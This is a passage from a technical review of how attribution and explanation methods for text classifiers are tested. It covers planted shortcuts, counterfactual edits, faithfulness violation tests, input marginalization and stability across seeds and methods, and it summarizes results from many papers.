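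When the image contained the tag and the classifier relied on it, the maps usually showed it. For X-rays of hands, the maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients had similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.67 when compared with a map that highlighted only the tag. The methods had trouble with the blur even when the researchers knew about it.

On hand X-rays without the tag, maps from spurious and normal classifiers had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for the same three methods. This difference isn't much of a warning to a developer, who usually has only one classifier to examine and so can't compare maps. A map of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag. Similarly, if a text classifier relies on the word "Posting", the explanation of a message that doesn't contain the word can't reveal that reliance.

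The three methods also produced false alarms. Normal classifiers hardly responded to the tag when they received hand X-rays containing it, but the methods' maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.56 to the map that highlighted only the tag. The protocol of Bastings and colleagues has no equivalent check, but one could add it by giving the synthetic texts to the classifier trained on the original data and counting how often each method highlights the artificial tokens.

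Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for a spurious classifier was 4, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible false clues. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 3 in both cases, so the maps made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received both a warning and explanations that score concepts the user names in advance.

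*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown clues. It also studies images, and it reports results separately for images with and without the clue. This distinction is useful for text too, because a method that can find a shortcut only in texts that contain it must be run on many texts.

### Pooling scores over many texts

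In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) looked for patterns across thousands of explanations. They scored the tokens in each text with the gradient L2 norm, because it had worked best for BERT, and kept the five highest-scoring tokens. This turned each text into a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, nearly all zero. They then used a standard clustering program to group texts in which similar tokens scored highly.

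The first test planted a two-token rule in SST-2. Clustering the attributions produced three clusters, one of which contained all 227 texts with the planted rule and no others. Clustering BERT's internal summary of each text, without any attributions, worked equally well here, but the attributions were more useful on real data.

Ebert and colleagues sorted 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative into five clusters. In four of the clusters, the top tokens were mostly words such as "terrible" and "worst". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", from ratings such as "4/10". Ratings appeared in 98% of the reviews in this cluster, but in no more than 12% of the reviews in any cluster based on BERT's internal summaries. Integrated gradients also did poorly.

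The cluster contained only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. In most of the others, at most one digit was among the five highest-scoring tokens. Either BERT relied less on the rating in those reviews, or the gradient norm failed to detect that reliance. Nobody knows which, because the ratings occurred naturally, unlike the planted rule. Researchers had already found the rating shortcut by reading reviews, so this is weaker evidence that pooling can reveal an unsuspected clue.

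Pooling revealed a less familiar pattern in the Wikipedia comments. More than 1% of the test set consisted of automatically generated, non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:". BERT apparently treated the phrase as a strong sign that a comment was harmless.

Ebert and colleagues checked some of their findings by changing texts. They inserted the ten tokens with the highest average scores in toxic comments, one at a time, into 10,000 non-toxic comments. The predicted probability of toxicity rose by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for ten tokens chosen by their statistical association with the toxic label. Masking the high-scoring tokens in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the statistically chosen tokens. The scores therefore identified words that the classifier responds to strongly, but this is not necessarily a fault, because a toxicity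 classifier should respond to some words. Pooling also ignores word order, position and text length, so it can't distinguish "#0" before "#1" from "#1" before "#0".

Some developers skip such checks. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language classifiers rely less on shortcuts, computes integrated gradients for each training text and treats the highest-scoring tokens as the shortcuts. This assumes that the scores are accurate. The BERT results above give reason to doubt that, although *DBR* combines each token's integrated gradients into a single score in a different way. The method also assumes that important words are shortcuts, but the most important word in a sentiment classifier may be one it should use, such as "superb".

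*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for unknown shortcuts without using attributions. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that tests whether a text contains it. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label. To find out whether a classifier uses a pattern, it rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, then measures how the prediction changes.

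On MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, ten patterns passed the statistical test. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern made the odds of a "contradiction" label ten times higher, yet removing it had no clear effect on either classifier's predictions. Because a classifier may not use a clue that is present in its data, Bastings and colleagues had to verify that their classifiers used the planted tokens. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits often remove several patterns at once and may also change other things, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of any one pattern.

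## Counterfactual edits: comparing attributed words with causal effects

Planted clues require researchers to alter the training data, but a counterfactual edit tests an already trained classifier on ordinary text. A researcher changes only one thing in a text and records how the output changes. The result can be used to check an attribution if the edit tests what the attribution score is meant to measure.

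### Relevant to the model or relevant to the label

Researchers use "causal word" in two senses. A word is causally relevant to the model if changing it changes the model's output, and to the label if it is part of what makes the text a positive review or a toxic comment. "Superb" is usually relevant to both, but a shortcut is relevant only to the model.

*Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) discusses the sentence "This Spielberg film was wonderful". The director's name doesn't make the review positive, but a classifier may have learned to rely on it if "Spielberg" appeared mostly in positive training reviews. If so, replacing the name with another would lower the predicted probability of a positive review, and a faithful attribution should give "Spielberg" a high score. An attribution that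 highlighted only "wonderful" would look more sensible but would hide the classifier's reliance on the name.

Song and colleagues conflate the two senses in their method, which aims to make classifiers less dependent on shortcuts. They compute integrated gradients for the training texts, average the scores for each word, and call the top 20% "candidate causal words". Then they search for groups of up to three of these words whose replacement changes the prediction most. They replace each word with its antonym, or with the mask token if it has none. The more the prediction changes, the more likely they consider the group to be a "robust causal feature". Finally, they train the model to treat the original and the edited text as opposites.

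If the classifier relies on "Spielberg", this procedure could make the problem worse. The name has no antonym, so the procedure replaces it with the mask token, and the prediction changes a lot. The method would then count the name as a robust causal feature and teach the classifier that removing it reverses the review's meaning. *DBR*, the method from the previous section, uses the same kind of score but assumes that the highest-scoring tokens are shortcuts. Integrated gradients can't show whether a given word is a shortcut or a causal feature, because that depends on the task and not on the model.

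A word can correlate with a classifier's output without affecting it. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) imagine a sentiment classifier for news articles. Journalists may use harsh adjectives when they write about a controversial politician, so the politician's name would correlate with negative predictions even if the classifier responded only to the adjectives. Someone who saw the correlation might wrongly conclude that the classifier is politically biased. Changing the name and keeping the adjectives would show whether the name has any effect.

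### The effect of an edit

If $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the edited text and $f$ the classifier's output, the effect of the edit on this prediction is

$$f(x') - f(x).$$

The average effect of one kind of edit, such as reversing the verdict on the food, is the mean over a set $D$ of pairs:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D}\big[f(x') - f(x)\big].$$

A leave-one-out score is the effect of deleting one token, with the sign reversed. An edit's average effect across texts can be small even when its effects on individual texts are large. For example, the average is zero if the edit raises the output by 0.3 in half of the texts and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half.

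Different edits to the same word can have very different effects. The review in the table below comes from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanation methods. Suppose a classifier adds 1 for each favorable verdict on the food, decor or service and subtracts 1 for each unfavorable one.

| Edit | Resulting text | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 1 | |
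| Delete "excellent" | Lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | −1 | −2 |
| Replace it with "superb" | Superb lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 1 | 0 |
| Replace it with "terrible" | Terrible lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | −3 | −4 |
| Remove the verdict on the food | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 0 | −1 |
| Reverse the verdict on the food | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | −1 | −2 |

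Leave-one-out gives "excellent" a score of 2, which correctly measures the effect of deleting the word. But "excellent" praises both the lobster and the decor, so its score doesn't show how much the verdict on the food matters. Reversing that verdict also lowers the output by 2, but for a different reason. Deletion removes both favorable verdicts, while the reversal makes the verdict on the food unfavorable and keeps the praise of the decor. The reversal required a second adjective, so no single-word edit could have had the same result.

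### CEBaB and the matching baseline

Abraham and colleagues collected many edits like the last two. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change what each review said about one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labeled each aspect in each text as positive, negative or not mentioned, and five people rated the text overall from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended one.

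People also rated the edited reviews, so the data show how an edit changes both human ratings and a classifier's predictions. The table gives the average change in stars when the verdict on an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

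BERT's response to service is about 45% larger than the raters' (1.42 stars versus 0.98), although the two sets of numbers have the same order and Abraham and colleagues describe them as well aligned. A faithful explanation of BERT should give 1.42, even though 0.98 is closer to how much service matters to people.

To evaluate an explanation method, they compared the effect it estimated, $\hat e$, with the measured effect of the edit:

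$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D}\text{Dist}\big(f(x') - f(x),\; \hat e(x)\big).$$

The output here is a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating, so an effect is a list of five changes. Of the three distances used, the L2 distance is sensitive to both the direction and the size of the effect, the cosine distance only to its direction, and the third only to its size.

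A naive baseline did best overall. To estimate the effect of reversing the verdict on the lobster, it picks another review that criticizes the food and the service, praises the ambiance and doesn't mention noise. It then subtracts the classifier's output for the lobster review from its output for the other review. Only two of the more sophisticated methods matched this baseline on any of the three distances. One of them, INLP, erases a concept from the model's internal representation. It tied with the baseline on cosine distance.

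This result is weaker evidence against the other methods than it seems, because four of them, including INLP and CausaLM, had less information than the baseline. The baseline had access to both the change that the edit would make and predicted labels for all four aspects, while those four had neither.

### Better estimates of concept effects

CausaLM estimates the effect of removing a concept without editing any text. Feder and colleagues train a second copy of BERT to "forget" the concept by penalizing it whenever the concept can be predicted from its internal representation. They also train this copy to retain a related concept. The estimated effect is the difference between the predictions of two classifiers, one built on the ordinary copy and one on the second copy.

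In the CausaLM paper's own tests, which used edited texts to measure the true effects, the method estimated large effects well. Removing the adjectives from reviews changed a sentiment classifier's probabilities by 0.397 on average, and CausaLM's estimate was 0.385. Simply comparing the average predictions for texts with and without the concept gave 0.01. Making adjectives strongly predictive of the label in the training data raised the true effect to 0.634 and the estimate to 0.603, while the simple comparison gave 0.126. CausaLM was less accurate for small effects. In one test, changing the race that a text suggested altered the output by 0.014, and the estimate was 0.046.

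In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a second model to imitate the classifier on both original and edited reviews. In one version, the second model receives the original review and a special token for the edit, such as "food becomes negative", and learns to predict the classifier's output for the edited review. For BERT on CEBaB, the L2 error was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Much of this gain came from training on human-written edits, as the error was 0.63 when pairs of existing reviews were used instead.

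A large language model can also write the edits. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and keep the others, and then ran the classifier on the result. They tested this on five classifiers, from DistilBERT to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Averaged over the classifiers and the three distances, these were the errors:

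| Source of the comparison text | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a smaller model trained on people's edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Matching method trained on ChatGPT's edits | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CEBaB's matching baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired verdict | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Gat and colleagues warn that the generated edits and the matching methods are not directly comparable, because a matching method can only choose from the reviews in its pool. When they added the human-written edits to the pool, the error of their own matching method fell to 0.09. Matching is also up to 1,000 times faster than generating text.

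Order-faithfulness is a proposed minimum standard for explanation methods. If a method scores one change higher than another, the first change should have a larger true average effect. Estimates from approximate counterfactuals provably meet this standard if the approximate texts have the same expected prediction as true counterfactuals would. That condition is hard to meet with rewrites by a real language model.

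### Concept scores are not word scores

All the methods in these four studies score concepts, such as food quality or the gender of a person in the text. Even ConceptSHAP, a method in the CEBaB comparison, assigns Shapley values to concepts rather than to words. None of the studies tested whether word scores from LIME, gradients or integrated gradients predict the edits' effects. The success of the matching baseline is therefore not evidence that word attributions are inaccurate.

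Word attributions therefore need their own tests, and a developer can't assume that the scores of the food words add up to the food's effect on the output. In the lobster review, "excellent" alone has a deletion score of 2, but removing the whole verdict on the food lowers the output by only 1.

Wu and colleagues give one example that connects word attributions with causal effects. They restricted integrated gradients to the part of their second model that stores a given concept, and applied it to a review that mentions loud music, tasteless decorations, friendly waiters and delicious pasta. For noise, "loud" had the most negative score. For service, "friendly" and "waiter" scored highly, but so did "delicious", which they consider an error. This example shows that the idea is workable, but one example can't establish that the scores are accurate. The scores also describe the second model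 rather than the original classifier.

### Testing the sign of a word's score

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether word scores have the right sign. They take the token $x^*$ with the largest absolute score $w(x^*)$, remove it, and record a violation if

$$w(x^*)\cdot\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*)\big] < 0,$$

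where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class. A token with a positive score should support the prediction, so removing it should lower the probability. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, blocking the model's attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token.

Integrated gradients violated this condition in 4% of cases for a model that answers questions about images and in 23% for a convolutional network for text. Raw attention weights violated it in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews and 28% on news articles. Because attention weights are never negative, a violation here means that removing the word with the most attention made the classifier more confident. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients reduced the rates to 2% and 3%.

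Most of the nine methods were based on attention, and the text classifiers were LSTMs and convolutional networks. The transformers in the study all answered questions about images, so the rates may not apply to BERT or today's language models. Violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to the text models, which is a reason to repeat the test on deeper ones.

A violation doesn't always mean that the score mismeasures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a classifier gives a review 3 points for "superb" alone, 3 for "flawless" alone, but only 2 for both together, because effusive reviews are often sarcastic. With the empty text as the baseline, scored 0, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each word a score of 1, half of the total. Yet removing either word raises the output from 2 to 3, so the scores divide the total correctly but have the wrong sign as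 estimates of the effect of removal.

The test also counts a wrong sign the same whether removing the word changes the probability by 0.001 or by 0.4. A method could therefore have many violations on texts where no single word matters much.

### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

Input marginalization measures the effect of replacing a word instead of deleting it. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, introduced it because they believed that gaps in a text cause misleading scores. The method masks a word, asks BERT which words could fill the gap, and averages the classifier's output over the candidates:

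$$\bar p_i = \sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(x \text{ with } v \text{ in position } i).$$

$P(v \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability BERT gives candidate $v$. The word's score is the difference between the log-odds of the original output and those of $\bar p_i$, where the log-odds of $p$ are $\log_2(p/(1-p))$. To save time, the method skips candidates with a probability below 0.00001.

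In one of their examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457. But BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it lowers the average, weighted by BERT's probabilities, by only about 0.001.

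The choice of alternatives also affects what a score means. In a review that called a film a bit disappointing, "bit" counted against the negative label under input marginalization, because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the review harsher. Replacing the word with a padding token did not show this effect.

Kim and colleagues reported that their method, input marginalization, beat two simpler ones, which replace the word with a padding token or an "unknown" token. They replaced the words with the highest attribution scores with BERT's suggestions and measured the area under the curve of the falling probability, where lower is better. On 700 movie-review sentences, input marginalization scored 0.497, compared with 0.517 for unknown tokens and 0.528 for padding. It also gave lower attribution scores to words that people had labeled neutral, averaging 0.053 compared with 0.175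 for padding.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, showed that this comparison favors input marginalization, because the method and the test both use BERT to replace words. They reproduced the result and then added a test and a scoring method that both simply delete words. These are their results for BERT on the same kind of sentences (lower is better):

| Scoring method | Test that deletes words | Test that replaces words |
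|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| Leave-one-out, deleting the word | 0.424 | 0.507 |

Each method scores better on the test that resembles it, so neither result shows that one method is more accurate in general. In retraining tests, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization was better. The only significant difference favored leave-one-out. When they removed each method's top 10% of words, accuracy fell to 74.6% with leave-one-out and 76.2% with input marginalization.

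Their more basic objection concerns predictable words. In "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. If $q$ is the probability of the original word, and $p_{\text{alt}}$ is the average output for the other candidates, then

$$p(x) - \bar p_i = (1 - q)\,\big[p(x) - p_{\text{alt}}\big].$$

With $q = 0.979$, the drop can't exceed 0.021, however strongly the classifier responds to "stepping". Converting to log-odds can magnify a small drop when the classifier is very confident, but Pham and colleagues found that such words scored near zero, even after they randomized part of the classifier.

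They call these scores unfaithful, which is right if the reader wants to know how the classifier uses the word. But the scores measure something narrower, which is how much the output would change on average if someone erased the word and BERT predicted it from the context. That change is very small because BERT would nearly always predict "stepping".

Filling gaps with likely words did help LIME, whose random copies of a text normally lack about half of the words. Using BERT's top suggestions consistently improved its results in retraining tests. A text with ten gaps is much less natural than a text with one, so filling them can help LIME more than it can help methods that remove one word at a time.

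### Large language models as classifiers

LIME and SHAP need hundreds of queries per text, which is expensive when the classifier is a large commercial model. Tan, Cheung and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B which words had led to their decisions (*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, 2025). In one condition, they asked directly. In two others, the model first rewrote the review to reverse its own classification, then either picked the important words or revised an earlier choice with both versions available.

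To score the answers, the researchers masked the chosen words, had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and counted how often its classification changed. When they masked three words in each full-length IMDB review, Llama's classification changed 65% of the time without a counterfactual and 70% or 71% of the time with one. GPT-4o's changed 44% of the time without one and 46% with one. On short Amazon reviews, the counterfactuals made little difference and sometimes made the results slightly worse. Each dataset had only 100 reviews, so the improvement for GPT-4o amounts to two reviews.

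This measure is also a weak test of whether the model relied on the words. The model may fill a gap with a short phrase, and replacing "film" with "overrated film" could reverse the sentiment even if "film" had played no part in the original decision. Tan and colleagues didn't report a rate for randomly chosen words, which would have shown how often this happens.

Two studies from 2026 compared attributions with changes inside language models. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Some prompts included a suggestion that the writer was at fault. The researchers trained a small add-on module to edit the model's internal states so that it would respond as if the suggestion had been added or removed. They used integrated gradients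 to score the edit at each token.

Many of the highest scores were on whitespace, punctuation and the words of the question. In Gemma 4, nearly 30% of the four-space indents scored in the top 5%. To check whether such scores were noise, Im and colleagues copied the original models' internal states at these positions from a run with one prompt into a run with the other. This recovered 16% of the difference in output for Gemma and 19% for a DeepSeek model. Copying the states at the same number of random positions recovered one-half to one-eighth as much.

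High scores on punctuation can therefore be accurate. But these scores concern the model's internal states at token positions, where it can store information from earlier text. They don't show that deleting an indent from the text would change the answer.

The other study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), found much weaker agreement in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of separate features, and trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of movie reviews from those features. They scored each feature with SHAP, then strengthened it inside GPT-2 and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

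Across 116 features, SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the features' effects. They did not correlate significantly with the direction of those effects (−0.05 for one classifier and −0.16 for the other). In another test, which used edited sentences, the attribution methods could identify the features that changed when a sentiment clause was added (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but not when the only sentiment word was deleted (0.52).

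This evidence concerns internal features rather than words, and part of the mismatch may not come from errors in SHAP. The SHAP scores explained the small classifiers, while the interventions measured changes in GPT-2's own output. A feature could be useful to the classifier without affecting GPT-2's choice of words. Averaging the scores over many texts may also have made them worse at predicting the direction of an effect. In a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score changes sign when the feature crosses its average, so over many typical texts the positive and negative scores nearly cancel, and the sign of the remainder is largely accidental. Scores for individual texts predicted the direction better, but the correlation was still only about 0.1.

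### Limits of edits

An edit rarely changes only one thing. In CEBaB, the distance between original and edited reviews, on a scale where 0 means no change, peaks at around 0.28 and again at around 0.77, so many of the edits were substantial rewrites. They may also have changed the length, tone or amount of detail, and the measured effect includes the classifier's response to these changes too. The aspect labels can be used to detect unwanted changes only in the four aspects.

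To estimate the size of this problem, researchers could have people rewrite a review just as heavily without changing any verdict. If the output changed as much as it did when the verdict on the food was reversed, the reversed verdict could not be the explanation.

It is sometimes unclear which words a counterfactual edit should keep. Feder and colleagues point out that Donald Trump's presence in an article affects which adjectives the journalist uses. Replacing his name and keeping the adjectives measures the classifier's direct response to the name. Rewriting the article as the journalist would have written it about someone else measures a broader effect, which includes the effect of the adjectives. Both measurements are legitimate, but an attribution score for the word "Trump" should be compared only with the first.

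A crowdworker who has to make dozens of reviews negative may also keep using the same few phrases, and the measured effect would then depend on how the classifier responds to those phrases. Abraham and colleagues found that knowing which worker wrote a text had negligible predictive value, so individual habits are unlikely to be a problem in their data. This check would not detect habits that all the workers shared.

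Language models introduce their own biases into the edits they write. Gat and colleagues discarded some of ChatGPT's rewrites from their training data because the rewrites had changed aspects of the text other than the intended one. They detected these rewrites with classifiers, which can also make mistakes. In input marginalization, a word's score depends on the probabilities BERT assigns to replacement words as well as on the classifier. The risk is even greater when the same model classifies the reviews, chooses the words, writes the replacements and judges the results, as in the tests by Tan and colleagues.

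## Stability tests: retrained models, random weights and rival methods

In a stability test, the researcher changes one thing, such as the random seed used in training, the model's weights, the attribution method or the wording of the text, and checks whether the attribution scores change as much as expected. Unlike a test that compares scores with the measured effect of an edit, a stability test relies on the researcher's expectation, so its result can mislead if that expectation is wrong.

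The safest expectation is that a method will give the same scores each time it is run on the same model and text. LIME can fail even this test because it draws new randomly altered copies of the text on each run. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the method's problems, lists repeated runs and sampling among the causes of unstable explanations. Any difference between these runs is estimation error, since the model and text are unchanged. The tests below change more than the random sample, so the correct scores may change too.

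### Two seeds and an untrained head

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested how much attribution scores depend on random starting weights. The four datasets were financial news headlines, SST-2, IMDB, and short biographies labeled with one of 28 professions. Each classifier had a pretrained encoder (BERT, RoBERTa, or a smaller version of one of them), which represents every token in its context, and a new two-layer head, which turns those representations into a label. Training adjusted the head and at most the last two layers of the encoder.

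The researchers trained each classifier twice, with different starting weights for the head. The two copies gave the same label to 88–98% of the test texts. The researchers also made an "untrained" version by replacing the weights in the first copy's head with random ones.

To compare two explanations, they took the top quarter of the tokens in each, $A$ and $B$, and computed the Jaccard similarity:

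$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In one review sentence, each copy's top quarter had six tokens, and only "at" and "yarn" were in both. The two sets contained ten different tokens, so the overlap was 20%. Two random rankings would overlap by about 14%.

The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and encoder. The last column counts the combinations in which the two overlaps were within 10 points of each other.

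| Method | Two trained heads | Trained and untrained head | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |

With plain gradients, the top words for a trained classifier were as similar to those for a random head as to those for another trained head. Only SHAP showed a clear difference between the two comparisons.

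Zafar and colleagues also ran a deletion test, replacing tokens with the "unknown" token, highest score first, until the label changed. For the trained BERT classifier on SST-2, this took 22% of the tokens for SHAP, 50% for plain gradients and 61% for random scores. With the untrained head, the figures were 26%, 42% and 49%. SHAP required fewer replacements than random scores on all 16 untrained classifiers, plain gradients and SmoothGrad on 15, and integrated gradients on 13.

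### Different scores can both be faithful

Zafar and colleagues count differences in attributions between seeds as a failure of the attribution methods. They cite Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement of equal attributions, but that requirement applies only to networks whose outputs match on every possible input. Zafar and colleagues' copies agreed only on most labels. Each copy could rely on different words, as with "Posting" and "Host" in the newsgroup example, and faithful explanations would then differ.

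Their results suggest that the copies did differ in this way. Integrated gradients had the lowest overlap between seeds, even though it provably satisfies the requirement of Sundararajan and colleagues. Its scores can therefore differ only if the models do, apart from errors in approximating the integral with 50 steps.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes it as many models fitting the data equally well while processing it in substantially different ways. *Can we Agree?* (2023) warns that the effect makes it difficult to learn which features matter for a task. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues conclude that even a faithful post-hoc explanation can be arbitrary, since another equally good model might have had a different one. The collinearity theorem implies that no single feature ranking can then be faithful to all of these models.

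Changing the random seed used in training can greatly change a model's attributions. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, 200 times to distinguish news from opinion articles, varying only the seed. For two short texts that the models labeled identically, LRP scores from different models had correlations of 0.15 and 0.39. Restricting the comparison to the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, hardly changed these figures. For one article, the LRP scores emphasized punctuation and conjunctions in two models, but nouns such as "parties" and "government" in a third.

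The same research group then tested when the scores are stable. For *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) created ten-word sentences in which only one word distinguished the classes, "John" or "James". They fine-tuned 200 models and compared each model's LRP scores with the average of the others. The correlation was close to 1, and the scores were high only for the name. When they replaced "James" with random words, so that the absence of "John" defined the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. If each explanation is a shared pattern plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to about 0.5 between two individual models.

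These results support the view that much of the variation comes from the models. LRP gave nearly identical scores across seeds when the models had only one word to rely on. In the class with no distinguishing word, the highest average scores were near the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. This resembles the position preferences that Kamp and colleagues found, but it is unclear whether the models relied on those positions.

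### How random is an untrained classifier?

The comparison with untrained heads has a different weakness, because the encoder kept everything it had learned. Zafar and colleagues report results on two sets of movie reviews, where guessing would be right about half the time. The classifiers with untrained heads were right only 20–30% of the time in five of eight cases, and 80% of the time in another. Swapping the labels would turn an accuracy of 20% into 80%. In these cases the encoder had evidently separated positive from negative reviews, and the random head had assigned the labels more or less by chance.

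Swapped labels could also explain part of SHAP's advantage. SHAP scores have a sign, but Zafar and colleagues reduced the gradient-based scores to their L2 norms, which don't. If the labels are swapped, a word that supports "positive" in the trained classifier counts against it in the untrained one. SHAP would put such a word at opposite ends of its two rankings, but a norm could rank it high in both. The comparison also covered only texts that both classifiers labeled the same. For BERT on SST-2, that was at most about a third of the texts, judging from the accuracies.

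The original version of this test is stricter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) randomized the weights of image classifiers, either all at once, progressively through the network, or one layer at a time. For example, the gradient of a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights must give new scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomized the encoder layers of a BERT classifier as well. The integrated-gradients scores then looked arbitrary and were fairly dissimilar to the original ones. This suggests that much of the overlap Zafar and colleagues found for that method comes from the encoder.

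Even with full randomization, a method can pass the test on one task and fail it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients highlighted the right object in trained models, and their maps looked clearly different from a random model's. If an image contains only one object, a trained and a random model may both respond to it, and their maps can look alike without either map being wrong.

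A faithful attribution method should beat random scores even on an untrained classifier, because a random head still responds to some words more than others. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned its task. Zafar and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing such scores with those from an untrained model.

Because the overlaps for plain gradients were similar, whatever the cause, a developer who saw only the top words by gradient norm would have had difficulty telling a trained head from a random one. The differences between seeds also mean that explanations of an old classifier may not apply after retraining, even if nearly all the labels stay the same.

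### How much methods disagree

Comparing methods on the same model and text avoids the objection that two models may work differently. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on DistilBERT and on a bidirectional LSTM. One was DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues), which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. Two others, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, approximate Shapley values by building on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.1 means that two rankings put 55% of all word pairs in the same order.

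| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
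| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

On DistilBERT, only methods that share most of their calculation agreed even moderately. Agreement was much higher on the LSTM, but not for every task. Agreement between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, for example, was 0.87 on the reviews in SST-2 but 0.25 on the sentence pairs in SNLI. All of these methods would agree if each word contributed independently, so the LSTM may have come closer to treating words independently when classifying reviews.

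Correlations over a whole ranking can exaggerate the disagreement a reader would notice. For one SST-2 sentence, the average $\tau$ was 0.01, although nearly all methods highlighted the word "technically". Most words in a sentence have little effect, so their order near the bottom of the ranking may be almost arbitrary.

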